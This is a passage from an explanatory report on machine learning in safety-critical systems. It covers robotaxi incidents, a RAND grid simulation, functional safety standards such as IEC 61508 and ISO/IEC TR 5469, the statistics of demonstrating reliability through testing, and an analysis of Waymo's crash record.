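Better pedestrian recognition alone might not have prevented the dragging. The collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so the woman's position led to the wrong response, not how she was classified. As in Tempe, the harm came from a sensing error combined with rules that engineers had written for simpler situations.

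### Waymo in San Francisco: a whole fleet at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions or in the road and blocked the traffic behind them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

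According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they passed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. But the cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The company said so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer. Waymo said it had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. It promised an update that would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

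One car that waits for confirmation at a broken traffic light causes a short delay. When hundreds of cars run the same software and meet the same conditions, they all request confirmation and depend on the same group of people to answer. Human drivers also slowed down that evening, but they didn't need anyone's permission to continue. Solar inverters in California disconnected together in 2016 for a similar reason, since many of them responded to the same conditions in the same way.

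The case also shows how a failure in one kind of infrastructure can spread to another. The robotaxis had charged batteries and working sensors, but they drove on streets whose traffic lights needed mains power. A test of one car at one dark junction would probably have found nothing wrong. Waymo would have had to simulate the whole fleet and its remote staff during a large power cut to expose the problem.

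### RAND's simulated grid

A grid could also develop problems because many operators adopt AI, even if each system works well alone. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in a RAND working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, using a model from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another.

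The simulated grid has two kinds of operator. Generators pay to produce power, and load aggregators earn money by supplying it to groups of customers. The researchers measured the performance of the whole grid as the aggregators' benefits minus the generators' costs, with a large penalty if supply and demand don't match. At each step, the simulation picks one operator at random to change its output or load, unless a communications failure has cut that operator off. The operator then chooses action *a* with probability

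$$P(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{T u(b)}}$$

where *u(a)* is the payoff from that action and the sum covers every action *b* available to the operator. This is the softmax formula again. With a high value of *T*, the operator almost always picks the best action, and with a low value it picks bad ones more often.

The researchers tested four possible effects of AI. In one version, operators with AI could choose from every possible action, while those without it could make only small changes from their current position. In the other three, AI gave operators more frequent turns, fewer communications failures or a higher *T*. The researchers varied the number of operators with AI and ran each combination 50 times for 1,000 steps, about 1,400 runs in total.

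Only the wider choice of actions harmed the grid. When a few operators had this choice, performance rose and stayed close to its best level, near zero on the model's scale. As the number of these operators grew, more runs fell towards a much worse level, around −4.5 million. Once performance started to fall, it rarely recovered.

The formula explains why. Every operator occasionally makes a bad choice, but if operators are limited to small changes, others can correct the mistake. An operator with a full range of actions can make a very large change in a single step, and the next operator may be unable to compensate or may make another mistake. The working paper attributes the decline mainly to the size of the changes, whereas a RAND article for general readers says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves.

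When the researchers limited operators with AI to small changes as well, the grid became stable. Its final performance, about −970,000, was much better than the bad level but much worse than its average of about −15,000 when only a few operators used unrestricted AI. Limits on what a controller may do can therefore reduce performance.

The study is weak evidence about real grids. Nothing in the simulation learns, and "AI" mostly means a longer list of options with the same chance of a bad choice. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they adapted. Their version also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, so it cannot show whether AI would cause a blackout. The result is more useful as an argument for limiting how far any automated controller can move equipment in one step.

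### How much the accident record shows

No well-known investigation has traced a large blackout or a mass-casualty accident to machine learning. The blackouts of 2003 and 2025 and the 737 MAX crashes had other causes. The Tempe and Cruise crashes each harmed one pedestrian, and in both cases investigators also found causes unrelated to a learned model.

The absence of grid-wide blackouts caused by learned controllers is very little evidence that they are safe, because they do not yet run whole grids. Robotaxis have driven far enough to provide real evidence about ordinary crashes, but one car can injure only a limited number of people. A fault across a whole fleet could do much more harm, and companies have operated large driverless fleets for only a few years. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before one first injured a pedestrian, in the San Francisco crash.

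Investigators may also miss the contribution of advisory AI. If a poor forecast left a grid short of power, they might record a forecasting error or an operator's bad decision without examining how the model was trained.

The record also depends on what companies disclose. Lawyers hired by Cruise found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day. Staff played or tried to play a video of it at those briefings, but poor internet connections interfered with several showings, and nobody described the dragging to the state and federal safety regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash.

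## What do established safety standards demand of software, and where does machine learning not fit?

Engineers wrote the main safety standards for programs whose rules a person had chosen, not for models that learn from data. Most follow the same method. A team identifies the hazards, rates the severity and likelihood of each, decides how reliable each safety function has to be and develops it with matching rigour. Someone independent then assesses the work, and the team controls every later change. The most general standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic safety systems in any industry.

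### From a hazard to a tested function

Take a driverless metro train with a function that stops it before a red signal. (The figures in this example are hypothetical.)

Engineers start a hazard analysis by listing what could go wrong, often using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which applies guide words such as "no", "late" and "less" to everything the system does. For the brake command, the team would consider no braking, late braking and weak braking, any of which could let the train pass the signal and enter track that another train occupies. The team also considers braking without a reason, which could throw standing passengers to the floor. Applying the guide word "more" to MCAS on the 737 MAX would have led engineers to consider repeated activations.

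Under IEC 61508, the preferred way to deal with a hazard is to design it out, followed by adding protective devices and then warning users. For example, a bridge that carries one rail line over another removes the risk of a collision at the crossing. The stopping function is a protective device for places where a bridge is impossible or too expensive.

Next the team works out how often the function may fail. Suppose the regulator tolerates one collision from this cause per billion hours of train operation, and that one in five trains that pass a red signal hits something. The highest acceptable rate of dangerous failures is then

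$$\frac{10^{-9}}{0.2} = 5 \times 10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}$$

or one in 200 million hours. This falls in the strictest of the four safety integrity levels (SILs).

The team then writes requirements, for example that the train must apply its emergency brake once the distance to the signal is no more than its stopping distance. A train travelling at 20 metres per second and decelerating at 1 metre per second squared needs 200 metres to stop, plus another 10 metres if the brakes take half a second to act. A programmer writes code that compares the remaining distance with 210 metres, and a tester tests it at 209 and 211 metres.

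The team uses *tracing* to record which code implements each requirement and which test checks it. Tracing forward from the requirements finds any that nobody implemented, and tracing backward from the code finds code that matches no requirement. Tracing can't find a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as the routing rule that NATS left out of its formal requirements.

How independent the assessor must be depends on the level. At SIL 1 an independent person may do the assessment, but SIL 4 requires a separate organisation. After any change, engineers analyse which parts it could affect and retest them. If the metro buys trains with weaker brakes, the 210-metre figure is wrong, and the record shows which code and tests depend on it.

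### Failure-rate targets

IEC 61508 sets these ranges for functions that work continuously or that the system needs often.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

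If a function is needed no more than once a year, as is usually the case for a turbine overspeed trip, the standard rates it by the chance that it fails when needed. For SIL 4, that chance is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

Aviation regulators base the safety target for an aircraft system on the worst effect its failure could have. The software standard DO-178C has a matching level for the system's code.

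| Worst effect | Target per flight hour | DO-178C level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous, such as a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major, such as injuries or a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| None | No target | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. So the target applies to each type of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole.

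### Grading the work instead of the software

Hardware such as relays wears out, so manufacturers can measure how often it fails by running thousands of units and counting the failures. Software failures come from errors rather than wear, and engineers call them *systematic failures*. The same inputs and timing produce the same failure every time, and only a change to the design can remove the error.

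An error of this kind still causes failures at some rate, but the rate depends on how often the triggering input occurs. Nobody could have calculated from the code how many flight plans NATS's software would process before one stopped it. A rate of one failure in a billion hours is also far too low to measure by testing the software before use.

The standards therefore set requirements for how developers make the software. IEC 61508 has long tables that mark each technique as recommended, highly recommended or not recommended at each SIL. DO-178C requires developers to meet 26 objectives at level D, rising to 71 at level A.

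Many of the techniques concern *code coverage*, which measures how much of a program the tests have run. Suppose the metro's software brakes if the signal is red and the train is within its stopping distance, or if the signal data is missing. Full statement coverage requires the tests to run every line. Full branch coverage requires them to make the software both brake and not brake. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires them to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Testing four of the eight possible combinations is enough. IEC 61508 highly recommends this measure at SIL 4, and DO-178C requires it at level A.

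When engineers calculate a failure rate for a safety function, they normally count only hardware failures. They treat the software as adequate if its developers followed the techniques for the required level. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate. IEC 61508 calls the software's grade its *systematic capability*. According to a list of changes from the IEC (2026), the forthcoming edition separates this more clearly from the safety integrity level (SIL) that the function needs.

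Critics object that little evidence links these grades to actual failure rates. SIL 4 allows a tenth as many failures as SIL 3, but nobody has shown that the extra techniques cut software failures to a tenth. John McDermid, a computer scientist at the University of York, raised the problem in a 2001 paper, *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* In 2007 a committee of the US National Research Council also complained of a lack of data on software failures and on how well development methods work. It recommended that developers state exactly what they claim about a system and support it with direct evidence.

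Defenders of the process can point out that fatal airliner crashes caused by code that departed from its specification are extremely rare. The MCAS software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes did what its specification said. This record is good evidence that the process works as a whole, but it doesn't show which of the 71 objectives matter. If developers of a machine-learning system can't meet some of them, nobody can say how much less safe the system is as a result.

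### Rail, road and nuclear standards

Railways follow IEC 61508 most closely. The European standard for railway software, EN 50716, replaced two older standards in 2023. It uses the four levels from IEC 61508, adds a lower one called basic integrity, and has similar tables of techniques. It also bars one person from combining certain roles. For example, a designer may not validate their own software.

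The car industry adapted the method in ISO 26262. Engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often a car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or others could avoid it. Together, the ratings give a level from A to D, with D the strictest. The third rating usually depends on a driver who can brake or steer if the software fails, and a robotaxi has no such driver.

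ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers hazards from what *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls "correct but inadequate function". The Cruise crash in San Francisco is an example. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for situations the system handles badly, improve the system, and keep collecting data after release.

For highly automated cars, ISO 21448 suggests that engineers start from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle and derive performance targets for its components. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the standard for being vague about how to do this. A manufacturer might, for instance, decide what rate of serious crashes is acceptable but still not know how many pedestrians the camera model can be allowed to miss.

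Nuclear standards depart further from the SIL scheme. IEC 60880 applies only to software for the most important functions, such as shutting down the reactor, so it has one demanding set of rules and no scale of levels. IEC 62138 covers less important functions. IEC 60880 favours simple programs with predictable timing and requires designers to consider common-cause failure, which they often address with a second system of a different design. Both standards belong to the framework set by IEC 61513, which covers complete control systems. The IEC (2026) has revised IEC 61513 for the first time since 2011.

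### Where machine learning does not fit

Suppose the metro's signals can't send data to the train. Ordinary code still does the comparison with 210 metres, but a neural network now has to decide from camera images whether there is a red signal ahead.

Using machine learning hardly changes the hazard analysis or the required SIL. The first difficulty is specifying what the software must do. The fullest treatment is ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It explains that in machine learning the choice of training data replaces a formal specification of behaviour. An engineer can write "detect every red signal within 300 metres", but this doesn't define how a red signal looks through a wet lens, or whether a red light on the next track counts. The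 training images define these things implicitly. If no image shows a signal half covered by snow, the specification has a gap that can't be found by reading the written requirement.

The difficulty varies by task. TR 5469 contrasts detecting all pedestrians on a road, where the possible cases are hard to list, with detecting people near machinery. Standards for machinery sensors break detection down into measurable parts, such as a requirement that a set number of pixels return a given value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can apply these standards whatever technology the sensor uses. Detecting signals on a metro where they all have the same design and mounting height would be closer to the machinery case.

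An auditor can trace the 210-metre requirement to the line of the ordinary program that checks the distance, but cannot trace "ignore signals for the next track" to any group of numbers in the network, because recognition of a red signal is spread over perhaps millions of them. Nor can these numbers be treated as configuration data, which railway software already uses to describe track layouts. An engineer can check each entry in a track layout against the real track, but has nothing to check the network's numbers against.

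The requirements aren't separate inside the model, so the safety measures aren't either. Engineers usually design measures against different risks so that they don't interfere with each other, and test each one separately. If the metro's developers add night-time images to reduce missed signals after dark, the extra training could also change how the model handles fog. Change control then takes much more work. Analysing what a change affects is useful when it affects only two modules out of fifty, but retraining affects the whole model.

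Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. A typical network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds the results, replaces negative totals with zero and repeats this layer after layer. A programmer can write all of this without an "if" statement, so processing any image runs every line. A single test image therefore gives complete statement and branch coverage, even if the model's output is wrong.

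Code coverage is useful for ordinary software because the structure of the code roughly matches the structure of the problem. An untested branch often means an untested situation, such as missing signal data. A neural network has no branch for fog, so full coverage doesn't show whether anyone tested it in fog. Testing every possible input isn't feasible either, because even a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions.

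TR 5469 also goes through the techniques in IEC 61508 one by one. Many still apply, including failure analysis, response-time tests and version control. Coding rules and coverage measures work for the software libraries that run a model, but poorly or not at all for the model itself. Formal proof, which uses mathematics to show that software meets its specification, is possible for parts of an AI system but hardly for all of it. So a developer could truthfully claim that most of a system's code complies with IEC 61508 even though the learned part, which makes the difficult decision, does not.

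The word "validation" can mislead, because machine-learning developers use it for checking during training whether the model has stopped improving. A model they call "validated" may therefore not have been validated in the safety engineer's sense.

### What the standards say about AI

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and its table of software design techniques has one entry on AI, "artificial intelligence – fault correction". The table makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and marks it as not recommended at SIL 2 to 4. The entry is about AI that predicts and corrects faults in a running system, so it doesn't clearly cover a network that recognises signals. A developer can still use a technique marked "not recommended" by justifying it in the safety plan and agreeing it with the assessor. The standard's other tables are a larger obstacle because they demand tracing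 and coverage. Some other safety standards forbid AI outright.

ISO/IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024 to fill part of this gap. It sorts AI in two ways, first by how the AI is used.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the metro |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety system | A network recognises red signals and triggers the brake |
| A2 | Works within the safety system but doesn't make its decisions | A model detects a dirty camera lens |
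| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A tool suggests test cases |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Learned driving software brakes late, so the safety function has to act more often |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | A separate model predicts passenger numbers |

The second is by technology class. Class I is AI that existing safety standards can cover, such as a simple formula whose numbers an engineer can check. Class II AI needs additional methods, which developers can identify. For class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods.

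The class and level together determine what a developer should do. Existing standards are enough for class I and for anything at level D. Class II at the other levels needs additional measures as well. TR 5469 provides no way to use class III except at level D, and it restricts learning during operation to that level. So the metro's signal-recognition network would have to be class II, and its developers would have to stop training it before it entered service.

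The boundary between classes II and III is the weak part of the scheme. In one of the report's worked examples, a driverless warehouse truck uses a neural network to turn camera images into a map of distances, and ordinary code stops the truck if something is too close. The example lists properties the network needs, such as robustness to ageing cameras, and ways to check them, such as test plans and independent review. It places the network in class II because such methods exist for every property. But it gives no failure rate and no threshold that the checks must meet, so a developer could put a poor network in class II by listing the right kinds of test.

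TR 5469 describes two ways to verify a learned model. Developers can analyse the model until people understand what it will do, which would move it into class I but is usually harder, or they can judge it indirectly by how they built it. In another example, this means two people label each image independently and a third checks a random 10%. This is process-based assurance again, and the old criticism applies more strongly because engineers have decades of experience with conventional aircraft software but very little that connects labelling practices with accident rates.

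### The revisions under way in 2026

TR 5469 contains advice but no requirements. The first part of its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements that developers are meant to use alongside the existing standards, according to the project page for DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. According to ISO/IEC, the third part of TS 22440, which has worked examples, is still a draft, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

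The 61508 Association expects the third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, reported that the first committee draft came out in October 2022 and predicted that parts of it would make some people very unhappy. Voting on the software part closes on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC.

The new edition will cover AI in slightly more detail than the old one. The draft scope in *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, from the British standards body BSI, uses the three classes from TR 5469. The standard would apply to class I software and, in combination with TS 22440, to class II software. For class III, engineers could assign a SIL only to the hardware that runs the software. The IEC describes its additions on AI as a clarification of scope, with requirements limited to the hazard and risk analysis and references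 to guidance elsewhere.

If IEC 61508 comes out first and keeps the draft wording, it will refer developers of class II systems to an unfinished specification. Until that specification is finished, they would have to agree their methods with an assessor case by case, using TR 5469 as advice.

Railways are making a smaller change. EN 50716 already has provisions on AI and machine learning, and CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment, is meant to clarify how they apply to the tools developers use. Its changes are mostly editorial, and publication is planned for April 2027. The amendment would not give a metro a way to show that a neural network reading its signals is safe.

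## How much failure-free operation would show that a system is safe enough?

An assessor who can't trace a neural network's behaviour to written requirements can still run the system and count its failures. This works for both learned and conventional software because it doesn't require knowing how the software works. But a good safety system fails so rarely that the count usually stays at zero, and a mediocre system is nearly as likely as an excellent one to complete a short run without failing.

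### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in any one trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent of each other. A trial could be an hour of operation, a mile of driving or an emergency that a protection system has to handle. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

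$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 clean trials, for example, the bound is about 3 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of a clean record. The bound rises to about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two.

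The rule also gives the amount of testing a target requires. Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours without such a failure. One unit running continuously would take about 342,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 would take 34 years. The same fleet would need 30 hours to show that it meets the less strict SIL 1 limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, but the test would cover only 30 hours of weather.

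### How many miles for a driverless car?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) applied this reasoning to cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

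| What the test should show | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, reported injuries | Miles needed, reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Showing an improvement takes far more miles because chance can easily hide a small one. In 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and cars that are 20% safer would have about 43. Luck alone often produces a gap of that size, so a test of this length would have only a 50% chance of confirming the improvement. The 11 billion miles in the table raise that chance to 80%. An 80% chance of confirming a 5% improvement would require 215 billion miles.

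These are best-case figures, because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars protected their occupants better in crashes. A driverless car that matched the human rate at the start of a long test could have a higher death rate than human drivers by the end.

### Why testing alone can't reach the strictest targets

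Engineers were looking for shortcuts to this kind of testing long before driverless cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined the main ones and found that none worked for very low failure rates.

Developers can try to shorten testing by extrapolating from bug fixes. They test a program until it fails, fix the bug and repeat, then use a *reliability growth model* to project the trend in the failure rate. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for an aircraft after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

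Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion. Developers could then measure how often each version fails and calculate how often two fail together. That calculation is invalid if the versions share mistakes, and in the experiments that Butler and Finelli review, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

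Testing also cannot show that versions fail independently when failure rates are very low. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

A program that rarely has to act, and that a computer can test quickly, is an exception to Butler and Finelli's argument because it needs far less testing time. By their arithmetic, if a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 16 days. A reactor shutdown system is closer to this case than a flight controller, which processes ten or more inputs a second. But someone still has to check that each simulated emergency is realistic and each answer is correct.

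Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), reached a similar conclusion after examining several kinds of evidence, including testing, redundancy and good engineering practice. Combining them supports a stronger claim than any one alone, but that claim often still falls far short of the target. Society can then accept the system with limited confidence, refuse it, or set a less strict target at first. They regard setting a less strict target as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers shouldn't disguise as a technical finding.

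Readers have often taken this to mean that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The two researchers reject that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), their retrospective on the original paper. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests possible, but doubts about the simulator then limit the reliability that anyone can claim from them. The researchers also object when people cite their argument to defend judging software only by its development process.

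Scheduled air travel is remarkably safe, as Strigini (2025) accepts in *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, even though nobody proved that airliner software fails no more than once in a billion hours. But most of the evidence for that safety came from flights with passengers on board, so it couldn't have helped a regulator decide whether to approve the first aircraft.

### Adding what assessors already know

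The rule of three uses only the test results, so it leaves out other evidence such as years of design work and the records of similar systems. Bayesian methods can include this evidence. Before the test, an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. Together, these probabilities are called the *prior*. After the test, the assessor raises or lowers each probability according to how well that failure rate predicts the results.

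An assessor who initially treats all failure rates as equally likely gets the same 3/*n* bound as before. The prior shortens testing only if it contains real information. But *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor may have little basis for choosing.

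In *conservative Bayesian inference*, assessors state only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Earlier versions handled only tests without failures, which suited nuclear protection systems. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a more general form that allows for failures, because AI systems do fail in operation.

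Take a hypothetical car whose assessors are 90% confident that its death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly a tenth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate. The odds that the car is safer than human drivers therefore start at 9 to 1. After *n* miles without a death, they are

$$9 \times e^{(1.09-0.109)\times 10^{-8}\,n}$$

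For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. The assessors would need 300 million miles if they were only 50% confident at the start, and none if they were already 95% confident.

Much of the result comes from the starting belief, so an overconfident assessor could approve a dangerous car after very little driving. The method guards against invented detail in the prior, but it can't show whether the 90% is justified. Showing that would require records of how often systems turned out to be safe when assessors were 90% sure of them. Littlewood and Strigini complain that engineers have missed the chance to collect such evidence.

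The argument is most convincing for programs simple enough to have no faults. Suppose a plant has a complex controller that fails in 1 of 10,000 emergencies, and a simple shutdown program that assessors are 99% confident is perfect. The chance that both fail is then at most 1 in 10,000 times 1 in 100, or one in a million. This avoids the problem with voting programs, because a perfect program never fails, whatever the other one does. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes this as simple arithmetic, but the multiplication requires the assessors' doubts about the two programs to be unrelated. A program that matches its specification perfectly can also still be dangerous, as MCAS was.

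### When past operation stops counting

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, but real trials often aren't. A controller that reads a sensor ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, most of them nearly identical. Counting each as a separate trial would make an hour of calm weather look like strong evidence of safety. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) replaces the independence assumption with a model in which the chance of failure can depend on whether the previous run failed.

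Adding up hours across a fleet can also overstate how thoroughly a system has been tested. Ten thousand solar inverters running for an hour provide 10,000 hours of operation, but if they all run the same software on the same quiet grid, that software has been tested in only one situation. California's inverters ran for years before the Blue Cut fire exposed their shared flaw.

Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), defends the RAND calculation but points out that it assumes the car, its surroundings and how people use it all stay the same. Any distribution shift violates that assumption.

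Software updates are the hardest case because developers of learned systems release them often. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles support a claim only about the software version that drove them. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. Each version would drive 24 million miles. Even if no one died, the upper bound on its death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate. Under this rule, the fleet's developer could never show that any version was as safe as a human driver.

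Ignoring the miles driven before an update seems too strict if the update changes only the windscreen wipers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews Bayesian methods that carry some evidence over. One assumes that the new version improves on the old one, and another adds prior confidence that the software has no faults. The weak point is the assumption of improvement, which would not have held for NATS's flight-planning software in 2021, when a rewrite removed the check that had protected the earlier version.

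A more modest approach is to predict only the near future. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, the chance that a system with *T* failure-free hours will run for another *s* hours without failure is *T*/(*T* + *s*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, that is 50% for the next 1,000 but 99% for the next 10. The 2026 paper describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as failure-free operation accumulates. This limits the harm while evidence is scarce, though the formula still holds only if the software and conditions don't change.

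### Waymo's record

Waymo has the largest published record of driverless operation on public roads. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares three main types of crash with a human baseline.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
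|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals are approximate and come from a standard calculation for rare events, which treats the human crash rate as exact. They account for chance variation but not for errors in the comparison.

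The results vary by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404 for human drivers over the same distance. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against an expected 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include cases where someone else hit its car from behind. For head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

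The human rates come from police crash reports and mileage estimates for the same areas. They cover passenger vehicles on surface streets, not motorways, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for the other two outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

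The serious-injury figure is the least certain because it depends on about three crashes. Waymo requests the police report for each possible case and leaves the outcome as "unknown" if it can't get one in time. Three more serious-injury crashes would double Waymo's rate, which would still be about 90% below the human rate.

A fairer comparison might be with a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re did account for the car's age in a study of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, though that group still includes drunk and distracted drivers.

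Outsiders can check much of this work. Companies must report crashes to the US road safety regulator, and Waymo publishes the list of crashes it used, along with its mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) set out the method in a peer-reviewed journal when the total was 56.7 million miles, although Waymo carried out the research. The later totals use the same method but haven't been peer-reviewed. Companies don't have to report their mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American research institute funded by car insurers. Waymo does so voluntarily but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate comparable rates for them.

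There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have a lower rate of ordinary injury crashes in these cities than the average human driver. The gap is too large for chance or the reporting correction to explain. But the figures combine many software versions, because Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a useful comparison. They therefore describe the programme's history better than the safety of the latest update. Waymo relies on a safety case, not these statistics, to decide whether a new version is ready. Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts no one, such as when Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses.

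### What the record can say about deaths

Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but Waymo hasn't passed their test, which requires no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. Waymo's car didn't cause the crash, but the human death rate also includes people whose vehicles were hit while stopped. With one death, the test requires about 435 million miles, and it still assumes that the system doesn't change over those miles.

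At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. That is a rough comparison, because the national rate includes motorways and country roads. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result and doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths. It argues that its cars avoid common causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving, and the large fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely.

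The record is even weaker evidence about a fault shared by the whole fleet, because an update could introduce one after the cars drove those miles.

### Why grids can't produce a record like Waymo's

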